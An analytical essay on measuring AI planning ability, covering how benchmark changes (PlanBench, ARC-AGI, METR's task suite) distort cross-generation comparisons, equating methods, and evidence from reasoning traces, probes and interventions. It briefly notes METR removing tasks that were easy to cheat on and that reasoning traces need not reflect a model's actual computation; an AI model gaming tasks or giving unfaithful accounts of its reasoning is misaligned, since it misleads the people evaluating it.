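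Permitting tools also makes some failures more informative. When a model can run code, its mistakes can't be explained by the length of the answer or by losing its place. GPT-4o's failure with 20 pairs comes from only one conversation, but it is more worrying than a slip in a thousand moves of the Tower of Hanoi, because the model had everything it needed to test its plan but didn't test it.

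## Comparing model generations when the test changes

GPT-4 solved about 35% of PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues then gave o1-preview 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, and it solved 26 of them (23.63%). Comparing GPT-4's score on the standard problems with o1-preview's score on the larger ones would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had got worse at planning.

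The models had improved a lot, but the test had also become much harder. The mistake of comparing scores across different tests is easy to spot here because o1-preview was run on both. Often each model is run only on the test from its own generation, and then the scores can't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the test.

### What changed besides the number of blocks

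The largest standard problems have five blocks and need 16 actions, while the smallest new ones have six blocks and need 20. The two sets therefore have no problems of equal size on which to compare GPT-4 and o1-preview.

The 2024 paper also gives no score for GPT-4, or any other earlier model, on the 110 problems. GPT-4 would probably have done badly, since the step-by-step prompts in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* stopped helping it when problems had more than a few blocks, but those were different problems. *Visualizing Thought* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the Blocksworld Hard set, with o1-preview and o1-mini as baselines, but GPT-4o used the paper's diagram-based method, so its result doesn't show what the model can do alone.

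The prompt also changed, from an English description of the blocks in the standard test to rules and a problem written in PDDL for the larger problems. GPT-4 had done much worse in PDDL than in English. The notation may affect a reasoning model less, but these results don't show how much of o1-preview's drop came from the switch. The model may also have reached a limit on how long it could reason, because the number of reasoning tokens it used levelled off instead of continuing to rise with plan length.

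Most of the 26 successes were on problems that needed fewer than 28 actions. The paper's appendix includes one of o1-preview's failed plans for a larger problem. The starting tower, from top to bottom, is D, B, F, E, C, A, and the goal tower is D, B, C, A, F, E. The model put D on the table, lifted B, and at action 4 tried to stack B on C, which still had E and F on top of it. The rest of its 22-action plan is nearly right. If the model had put B on the table at action 4 and skipped the next two actions, the plan would have been valid and as short as possible, at 20 actions. A validator scores the plan zero, as it would a random list of moves.

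Blocksworld problems with 20 blocks are not necessarily beyond today's language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the problems set by Corrêa and colleagues, some of which had hundreds of blocks.

### Separating the model from the test

Write "new on old" for the new model's score on the old test, and so on. To compare two generations that took different tests, add and subtract the old model's score on the new test:

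new on new − old on old = [new on new − old on new] + [old on new − old on old]

The first bracket shows the effect of changing the model, because it compares two models on the same test. The second compares one model's scores on two tests, so any difference comes from the change of test.

The Rasch formula, in which the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, gives a simple example. Suppose the old model has ability 0 and the new one has ability 2, while the old test has difficulty 0 and the new one has difficulty 3. The expected scores are:

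| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 5% |
| New model | 88% | 27% |

The reported scores would be 50% for the old model on the old test and 27% for the new model on the harder new test, an apparent loss of 23 points. But the old model would score only 5% on the new test, which is 45 points lower than its score on the old test and 22 points lower than the new model's score.

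There is a second way to split the same change, which uses the new model's score on the old test:

new on new − old on old = [new on old − old on old] + [new on new − new on old]

Measuring the model's improvement on the old test gives a gain of 38 points from the model and a loss of 61 from the change of test. Measuring it on the new test gives a gain of 22 and a loss of 45. Both are correct, so the model's improvement in points has no single value. The same improvement adds fewer percentage points when scores are near 0% or 100%. Under the Rasch formula, however, the new model's odds of success are about 7.4 times the old model's on both tests, rising from 1 to 7.4 on the old test and from 0.05 to 0.37 on the new one.

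For o1-preview, only the second split is possible because GPT-4's score on the 110 larger problems is missing. o1-preview scored about 63 points higher than GPT-4 on the standard problems, but its score fell by 74 points on the larger ones. Together, these changes produce the apparent decline of 11 points.

The Rasch formula can also estimate GPT-4's missing score. If the gap between the two models was as large on big problems as on small ones, GPT-4 would have solved about 0.4% of the 110 problems, so probably none and perhaps one. Running GPT-4 would have tested that assumption, which could be wrong because a model could improve greatly on problems with five blocks and hardly at all on those with fifteen.

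### Progress that comes from the test

A change of test can also create the appearance of progress, most simply when the new test has an easier mix of problems. A model that solves 90% of the problems with short plans and 10% of those with long plans scores 50% when the test has equal numbers of each. If 80% of the problems in the next version of the test have short plans, the same model scores 74%.

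Leaked problems have a similar effect. A model that can solve 40% of problems by working them out, and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, will score 55%. Valmeekam and colleagues kept the same 600 problems in use from 2022 and acknowledge that results on a fixed set can only be an upper bound on a model's ability.

Prompts also improve over time. Removing the worked example from the prompt more than doubled Llama 3 70B's score. A tester who made that change between model generations could mistakenly attribute the gain to the newer model.

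Spending per problem has also grown. At 2024 prices, 100 problems cost $1.80 with GPT-4 and $42.12 with o1-preview, about 23 times as much. A fair comparison might give GPT-4 the same budget, for example for repeated attempts that an outside checker accepts or rejects. Valmeekam and colleagues mention an earlier test in which a similar setup solved 82% of a subset of the standard Blocksworld problems. In a longer study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (2025), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues report a case study in which other ways of using more computation did just as well as o1 at the same price. Part of the gap between generations therefore came from higher spending, although an outside checker provides help that o1-preview didn't have.

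### Controls and their limits

Several precautions can keep the model's contribution apart from the test's:

| Control | What it rules out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run old models on the new test | A harder or easier test passing for a change in the models | The old model is gone, or scores 0% or 100% |
| Keep some anchor problems identical | The same, without rerunning every old model | The anchors leak, or are all too easy or too hard |
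| Draw fresh problems from the same generator | Memorised answers | The model has memorised a method |
| Fix the test setup | Gains from better prompts, tools or larger budgets | The fixed setup suits one model better than another |
| Run a classical planner on both versions | An unnoticed change in difficulty | The planner solves everything, or finds different problems hard |
| Report scores by difficulty | A change in the mix of problems | The old and new tests cover different ranges |
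| Repeat the runs | Lucky and unlucky attempts | Every run shares the same fault |

Corrêa and colleagues combined several of these when they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 identical, freshly generated problems and ran three planners for comparison.

Even that design can't measure how much GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving each problem would score zero about one time in six, and a model with no ability would score zero every time. When both score zero, the test can't detect the difference between them, which could be large. GPT-4 might also have solved none of the 110 larger Blocksworld problems if it had been tested on them. Similarly, two models that score 100% may differ a great deal on harder problems. The remedy is to include problems of many sizes, so that each model gets some right and some wrong.

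Using fresh problems also adds noise to the scores. If a model would solve half of all the problems a generator could produce, its score on a random set of 45 will typically be within 7 or 8 percentage points of 50%, but its scores on two such sets will often differ by more than 10 points. A small change in score between versions therefore means little unless the sets are large or share some problems.

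A planner can help compare two versions of a test because its program doesn't change. If the planner's score falls from 60% to 45% between versions while the language models' score stays at 50%, the new version is probably harder and the models are probably better. This only works if the planner runs on the same computer with the same time limit both times. It wouldn't have helped much with the standard PlanBench set, because Fast Downward solved all 600 problems and would have done the same on a slightly harder set. The problems that are hard for planners also differ from those that are hard for language models, as the results for elevators and corridor tools showed.

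Researchers can lose the chance to retest old models because companies stop offering them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it revised its test suite in January 2026. Some were no longer available, others were too far behind to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. METR managed to test o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but anyone who designs a new planning test now can't run it on those two models. Anyone with a copy of an open model can run it again years later.

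Model generations are hardest to compare when the new test draws on a different ability. Huang and colleagues found that judging single steps and judging what can be reached behave like separate abilities, so the chance of succeeding at a task that needs both is the product of the chances for each. Suppose the old test needs only the first ability, and the old and new models score 50% and 88% on it. If the new test also needs the second, and both models have a 20% chance on that, they will score 10% and about 18%. The gain shrinks from 38 points to about 8, although the new model's advantage at judging single steps hasn't changed. Rerunning the old model gives the correct difference on the new test, but that difference doesn't measure the same thing as the difference on the old test.

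### Anchor problems

Schools and exam boards face this problem every year, when new students take a new exam. One standard solution, which psychologists call equating, is to keep some questions from the old exam and use them to put both exams on one scale.

Putting both versions on one scale with the Rasch formula takes three steps. The first is to analyse each version separately, setting the average ability of the models that took it to 0 so that the scale has a zero point. The second is to compare the average difficulty of the anchor problems in the two analyses. If it is 1 in the old analysis and −1 in the new one, the new models must be 2 units more able on average, because the problems haven't changed. The third is to add 2 to every ability and difficulty from the new analysis. A new model at 0 moves to 2 and a new problem at 1 moves to 3, which are the values in the earlier example.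 The model's chance of solving the problem is still 27%, because it depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty.

The anchors should also all shift by about the same amount, so uneven shifts are a sign that something is wrong. If most become 2 units easier but one becomes 5 units easier, that anchor's answer may have leaked, and the tester should leave it out. If the anchors about single steps shift a lot while those about reachability barely shift, the models have improved at single steps but barely at reachability, and a single scale can't represent both changes.

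Mixing a few dozen standard problems in with the 110 larger ones would have made the PlanBench comparison much more informative. Writing the standard problems in PDDL, like the larger ones, would also have shown how much the notation mattered to o1-preview. Equating requires each model's result on each problem, not just its total, and these results are available for PlanBench. The data published by Valmeekam and colleagues cover 11,076 items and 42 subjects, and include the prompts, the answers and a verdict on each plan.

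Models can serve as anchors too. When the same models have results on both tests, the change in each model's log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), estimates how much harder the second test is. If one difficulty scale covers both tests, the estimates should be similar for every model.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize. In the first two versions, a model sees a task and returns a grid of coloured squares. The third consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Planning is one of the four abilities it is meant to test, but unlike in PlanBench, the model isn't told what the actions do. The third version is also scored differently, by comparing the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a score of 8% doesn't mean that the model solved 8% of the games.

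Comparing scores across versions of ARC-AGI gives the same false impression of decline as PlanBench does. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. But GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, about 55 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the same test and about 85 points higher than its own score on ARC-AGI-3.

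ARC Prize's *Results* page lists many models tested on all three versions, so they can be tried as anchors. The last two columns give the change in log-odds from one version to the next, so a larger number means the later version was harder for that model.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Change from 1 to 2 | Change from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | 1.2 | 5.0 |
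| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 1.8 | −1.3 |

For these six models, ARC-AGI-2 is harder than ARC-AGI-1 by a fairly steady 1.2 to 1.8 units. One scale covers the two versions reasonably well. From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 the estimates run from −1.3 to 5.0, and the order of the models changes. GPT-5.6 beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 by almost 9 points on ARC-AGI-2 and lost to it by 65 on ARC-AGI-3. (The calculation is rough for ARC-AGI-3, because its scores aren't rates of success.)

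To some extent this must test a different ability, since exploring an unknown game is unlike completing a grid. But the list also mixes scores from different test setups, and the setup can affect a score as much as the model does.

### Two setups for the same games

OpenAI was surprised by GPT-5.6's low score and looked for causes in ARC Prize's software. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. On the 25 public games, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote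 about a sixth as much.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect in September 2026 when it tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
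| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do. Reasoning effort makes a large difference to scores in the standard setup but hardly any in the adapted one. Oddly, the model did worse in the standard setup with low effort than with none. ARC Prize doesn't average scores over several runs, so it is hard to tell whether that dip is real.

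Many reports then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the first score came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. (TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.) The decomposition works for setups just as it does for tests:

99.9 − 7.8 = [62.7 − 7.8] + [99.9 − 62.7]

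Of the 92-point gap, about 55 points separate the two models on the standard setup, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's setup. A 55-point jump within two months is still very large. The comparison lacks GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the adapted setup with the same private games. Its 38.3% on the public games suggests that it would have scored much higher than 7.8%, but the public games are a different set.

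ARC Prize says the two setups measure different things and now reports results from both. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. Either setup is fine for comparing generations if both models use the same one. I think the adapted score deserves more weight in deciding whether a model lacks an ability, at least when it is the higher score. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, even if they were good at planning.

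The same setup can also affect model generations differently. GPT-6 Astra wrote unusually compact notes in a shorthand that recorded where objects were and which actions came next. This helped in the standard setup, where it could keep only its notes. Some of the 55-point improvement may therefore come from better note-taking, which is useful for planning but is a narrower skill than readers might infer from the score.

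By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on the adapted setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). According to its *Blog*, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when frontier models scored under 1%. Compared like for like on the standard setup, scores therefore rose from under 1% to about 70% in eight months. The adapted score cannot show further improvement because it is already at 100%.

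### Leaks, luck and money on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize tests commercial models on games that it keeps off the public internet. The companies' computers still have to receive the games, so ARC Prize makes the companies promise not to keep the data. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year in case some of the data leaks anyway, but scores on different versions aren't comparable.

ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and private tasks. A model that has memorised the public tasks should do better on them, but the two sets also differ in difficulty. The public tasks are easier than the private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3, so equal scores on the two sets of ARC-AGI-3 games would be slightly suspicious. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, the reverse of what ARC Prize expects. This could be a sign of familiarity with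 the public games, but the 5.5-point gap is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize accepts as good agreement.

Spending is harder to hold constant. The foundation's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, yet every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above cost more, from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000. The adapted runs were cheaper than the standard ones at every effort level, so extra spending doesn't explain their higher scores, but it could explain part of the difference between Astra and earlier models run on smaller budgets.

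### METR's revised tasks

METR's time horizon should remain comparable across model generations when the test changes. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software or research, and many require looser planning than Blocksworld does. Because the scale is human time rather than a percentage of one test, adding harder tasks shouldn't by itself lower a model's result.

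In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and revised 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR then estimated some of the old models again:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
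| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

If METR had tested only new models on the new suite, the comparison would have been between GPT-5's 214 minutes on that suite and the later GPT-4 version's 8.5 minutes on the old one, a 25-fold increase. When both models are tested on the new suite, the increase is 59-fold. The 25-fold figure is the product of 59, the change in the model, and 0.42, the change in the test. On the old suite, GPT-5's lead was only 16-fold.

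All three figures describe the same two models. The uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for GPT-5 on the new suite is 117 to 480 minutes), but the pattern is systematic enough to affect the trend. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, which is equivalent to growing 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold per year.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. Two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so the choice of tasks affects the measured speed of progress. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the human time for the rest.

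When METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with its new ones, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before. This agreement is less reassuring because both trend lines use the same estimates for the earliest models.

METR had also switched to different testing software, so it checked the effect of that change separately. With the old tasks, switching software lowered o3's estimate from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Two of the five models it compared on those tasks, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better with the old software. With the new tasks, the three models it compared had almost the same results with either software. METR concludes that the tasks and random variation between runs account for most of the revisions.

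METR's published data would allow a further check, because 102 of the original 170 tasks stayed unchanged in the new suite. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 on those tasks could be compared with its lead on the 73 new ones. If the two leads match, the two suites measure much the same thing. If the lead is far larger on the new tasks, much of the faster trend comes from METR's choice of which tasks to add.

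## Evidence from reasoning traces and inside the model

A score can't show how a model reached its answers. The six-action plan for the three-block problem is the same whether a model searched for it, applied a recipe or copied it from a textbook, so a validator accepts it in every case. Renaming or enlarging the problem gives only indirect evidence of which method the model used, so researchers have also studied the text that models write before they answer and the numbers inside the networks.

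### Gemini's traces on Blocksworld

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning traces and found that it often solved Blocksworld problems by unstacking every block onto the table and then building the goal, without reusing parts of the starting towers.

A trace that Bohnet and colleagues published shows a more efficient method. The problem has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block b3 on block b16. Gemini starts at b3, finds the fact that b34 is on it, and soon lists all seven blocks above b3 in the right order, from b37 at the top to b34 at the bottom. It then lists the three blocks above b16. Neither list appears in the prompt, which gives the facts in shuffled order. The resulting plan has 22 actions.

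A reader can partly check a trace like this against the plan. Unstacking everything would have put 44 more blocks on the table and taken 90 actions in total, so a 22-action plan can't have come from that method. But the plan doesn't show exactly how the model found it, because different computations can lead to the same 22 actions.

The published text is also only a summary, because Google's public interface doesn't return the full trace. It skips from a sentence about starting to trace the stack to the finished list, leaving out the lookups in between. Bohnet and colleagues think Gemini works through the towers one step at a time, partly because the length of its traces grows in proportion to the length of the plan. They leave open whether it also has some internal map of the towers, which the trace could not show.

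### Trace length and difficulty

Kambhampati's group warns against treating traces as a record of thinking. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so training doesn't require the text before it to describe the computation accurately, or the length of that text to reflect the problem's difficulty.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the second point on a small model they trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how the search method A* had solved it. At each step, A* explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to go. The record has a line for every square that A* considers or explores, so its length measures how much searching the maze requires.

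On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more steps. The researchers then gave it 100 grids with no walls, and it solved 5 of them. On some of the easiest, it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. On mazes from another generator, the link between trace length and difficulty disappeared.

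Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, and much less on how hard the problem is. The empty grids were easy but unfamiliar, because an empty grid usually has many routes between two squares, while the training mazes have exactly one.

This weakens the argument by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple that the shorter traces near the point of collapse are a sign that the models were reasoning less. It also weakens the argument from Gemini's trace lengths, since Blocksworld is a familiar domain and trace length might be linked to difficulty only in familiar domains. However, the maze model learned only by imitating search records, with no general training on text and no reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that trace length doesn't always reflect difficulty, but it doesn't show that this happens in Gemini or o1.

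### Traces as working state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) suggest what traces do if they don't explain the model's reasoning. They imagine a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write down partial results and private abbreviations. They would need these notes to solve the problem, but a visitor might misread them, and most of the person's thinking would not be written down.

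A language model is in much the same position, because only the text so far carries over from one token to the next. (Models do store some earlier calculations to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text.)

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. The calculation for 42 is

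1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

A program needs the first five numbers to get the sixth, but the list doesn't show this calculation. The program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 instead of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, and the program would still get the right answer.

The account is a way of thinking about traces, not an experiment, but it fits the experiments that Levy and colleagues review. In some, models' traces omitted a factor that had influenced their answers. In others, including two from Kambhampati's group, models learned to write irrelevant traces and still answered correctly.

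On this account, Gemini may well have needed its list of blocks to produce the plan. A tester who can edit the trace could check by replacing one block in the list with another and letting the model continue. If the plan then unstacks the wrong block, the model was using the list. Even so, the list wouldn't show whether Gemini devised the method or remembered it.

### Probing hidden states

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a particular fact from these numbers, such as whether an action is legal. In a common form, it gives the probability of the fact as

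p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)),

where h is the hidden state and w·h means multiplying each of its numbers by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant c using examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. They keep the formula simple so that the probe can't do much of the reasoning itself.

Huang and colleagues at Monash University used probes to judge whether candidate answers to planning questions were valid, and compared them with the judgements that the models themselves gave. Averaged over several Qwen3.5 models, the probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%. The cases divide up like this:

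| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

In the 32% of cases at the top right, the model gave a wrong judgement although a probe could read the right one from its hidden states. Some failures therefore seem to occur even though the model has the information. The clearest case was predicting the state that an action leads to, where the probes were right 88% of the time, compared with about 58% for whether an action could ever become possible.

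But the 32% overstates how often this happens, because a probe can also be right by luck. In 32% of all cases the model was wrong and the probe was right, and in another 18% both were wrong. If the probe was guessing between two equally likely answers in those 18%, then about as many of its correct answers were also guesses. That leaves roughly 14% of all cases in which the model contained the right information but gave an answer that contradicted it.

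Huang and colleagues also tested what the probes mean. If a probe can't find the right judgement, the model presumably lacks the information, so they predicted in advance that supplying it would help more in those cases than in cases where the probe was right. Giving a model complete lists of what was reachable fixed 14.3% of the failures where the probe had also been wrong and 12.2% of those where it had been right. The difference was well within chance, so the probe results did not predict which failures the information would fix.

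### Information that doesn't lead to a plan

A probe can also work perfectly on a model that plans badly. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Some copies learned from plans by the planner Fast Downward, and others from random sequences of legal actions, with each sequence's final state as its goal. Each kind solved nearly all new problems similar to those it was trained on.

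Probes could tell legal next actions from illegal ones almost perfectly in both kinds of model, although the training had included only legal actions. When the researchers moved on to problems with six to ten blocks, the probes still worked well, but the models trained on random sequences didn't reach a single goal. These models lacked a way of getting to the goal, but they may have been using the information about legality, since more than half of their plans contained only legal actions.

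The models trained on Fast Downward's plans gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one in only 9% of the Blocksworld tests. They may still have learned the rules, because imitating efficient plans does not require giving a high probability to legal but pointless moves. Comparing only these probabilities would therefore underestimate what the models had learned about the rules, though a tester who relied only on the probes would overestimate how well they plan.

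Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models used the information that the probes found. Testing this requires changing the information and seeing whether the output changes.

### Changing the rhyme

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, on how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets (described in Nainani, Watts and colleagues, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025). The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude had written any of the second line, representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active inside the model. Normally the second line ended with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

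The model had apparently chosen a word to aim for and then written a line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that only an intervention can establish that a model planned in this way. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable, so a probe could probably read its later outputs in advance, but the program isn't planning. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes the later word and also shapes the words before it.

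By that standard, many models that can rhyme don't plan their rhymes. Gemma-2-2B also produced a good rhyme when given the same line about the carrot, but Nainani and colleagues found that the relevant representations affected its output only at the last word. The larger Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested rhymed more than half the time but seldom planned far ahead. They did plan in a simpler way, choosing "an" over "a" because the next word would be "accountant".

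*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a model may not use information a probe can read. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, probes could predict a couplet's rhyme from the hidden state at the end of its first line. When Ma and Rui replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, because they still relied on the last word of the first line.

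### Interventions on planning problems

A rhyme is only a few words away, and finding one doesn't require tracking a changing state. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran interventions on QwQ-32B using renamed Blocksworld problems, where the model has to learn what actions with names like "attack" do. As its reasoning traces went on, its representations of different names for the same action became more alike. This levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, when the model typically moved from examining single actions to combining them.

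The researchers took these later representations from successful attempts and inserted them near the start of new attempts. Accuracy rose by up to about 10 percentage points for some sets of names, but by much less on average. In the early layers, even inserting random numbers helped, perhaps by disrupting the words' misleading everyday meanings. From about layer 20 onwards, the later representations helped more than random numbers did.

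This is good evidence that QwQ-32B worked out at least part of what the new names meant, since it is unlikely to have seen most of these sets of names before. The change doesn't seem to be special to reasoning models. When the ordinary model QwQ was developed from read the same traces, its representations changed similarly. But the representations concern what the actions mean, so the experiment doesn't show how the model chooses its actions.

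*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further, but with a game-playing network that isn't a language model. Researchers located the network's internal plan in a box-pushing game and altered it, making the network carry out a worse plan. A comparable result in Blocksworld would be to change a language model's representation of the block it is going to move later and find that the model adjusts all its earlier actions to match.

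For language models, the evidence on planning problems is mostly about what hidden states contain. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which includes path-finding tasks, reports that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. It also finds that they keep information about correct continuations they didn't choose. Models could use this information to compare alternatives, but its presence doesn't show that they do.

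### A model with known training data

Outsiders don't know what most language models were trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch only on solutions to the 15-puzzle. In this puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved each with a conventional program, and trained the model on just the starting boards and the lists of moves.

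The model made exactly the same moves as the program on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. It solved two of the remaining four by a different route and failed on the other two. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It made its first wrong moves with high confidence, giving them a probability of more than 97%.

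Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably contained no starting board that close. Yet every training solution passed through a board one move from the end. The model makes that last move correctly when it reaches such a board through its own earlier moves, but fails when the same board is the starting position.

This model's behaviour partly supports each side of the debate. It produced correct solutions that it had never seen, so it was doing more than recalling answers, but its method worked only from the kind of starting position it was trained on. Someone who tested it only on the easiest boards would conclude that it couldn't solve the puzzle at all. Failing an easy problem is therefore good evidence that a model's ability is narrow, but weaker evidence that it has none.

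The maze model trained by Palod and colleagues solved most of the mazes like those in its training data but almost none of the empty grids. Large language models won't necessarily fail in the same way, because they learn from far more varied data and many also learn from their own attempts.

### Using this evidence when a model fails

Some of these methods work only when the model succeeds. Suppressing "rabbit" was informative because Claude would otherwise have reached that word. If a model never reaches a valid plan, there is no correct later step to suppress. Researchers can instead insert something the model seems to lack, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did. If the model then succeeds, its absence was a cause of the failure.

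A probe can't distinguish a fact the model recalled from one it worked out, because both look the same in the hidden state. A probe can show that a failing model had information it needed, which narrows down the cause of the failure.

When a model's training data are known, researchers can check whether a correct answer was new to the model, whether a failed problem was unlike anything it had been trained on, and whether a wrong plan was copied from the solution to another problem. For the leading models, only the developers could make these checks.

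Outsiders can edit the trace more easily when the model is open. Suppose a model fails the three-block problem after writing that B is still clear once A is on top of it. A tester can correct that line and let the model continue. If it now finds a valid plan, it had a workable method but got one fact wrong. If it writes the same invalid plan, the plan probably didn't depend on that line, and recall becomes a more likely explanation.
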